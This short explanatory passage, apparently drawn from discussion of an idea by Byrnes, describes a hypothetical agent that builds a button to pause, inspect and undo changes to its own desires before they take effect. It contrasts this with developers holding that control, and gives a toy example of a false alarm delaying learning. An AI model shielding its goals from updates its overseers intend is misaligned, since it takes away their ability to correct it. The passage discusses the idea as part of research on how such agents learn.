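Monitoring doesn't slow learning until it raises an alarm. Byrnes imagines an agent that builds itself a button to pause, inspect and undo changes to its desires before they take effect. Developers could hold such a control instead, but they would have to decide whether each change was a distortion or a justified response to new rewards. If a false alarm stopped all learning for ten visits while the tree's yield kept rising by 1 per visit, the agent's estimate would fall a further 10 behind.
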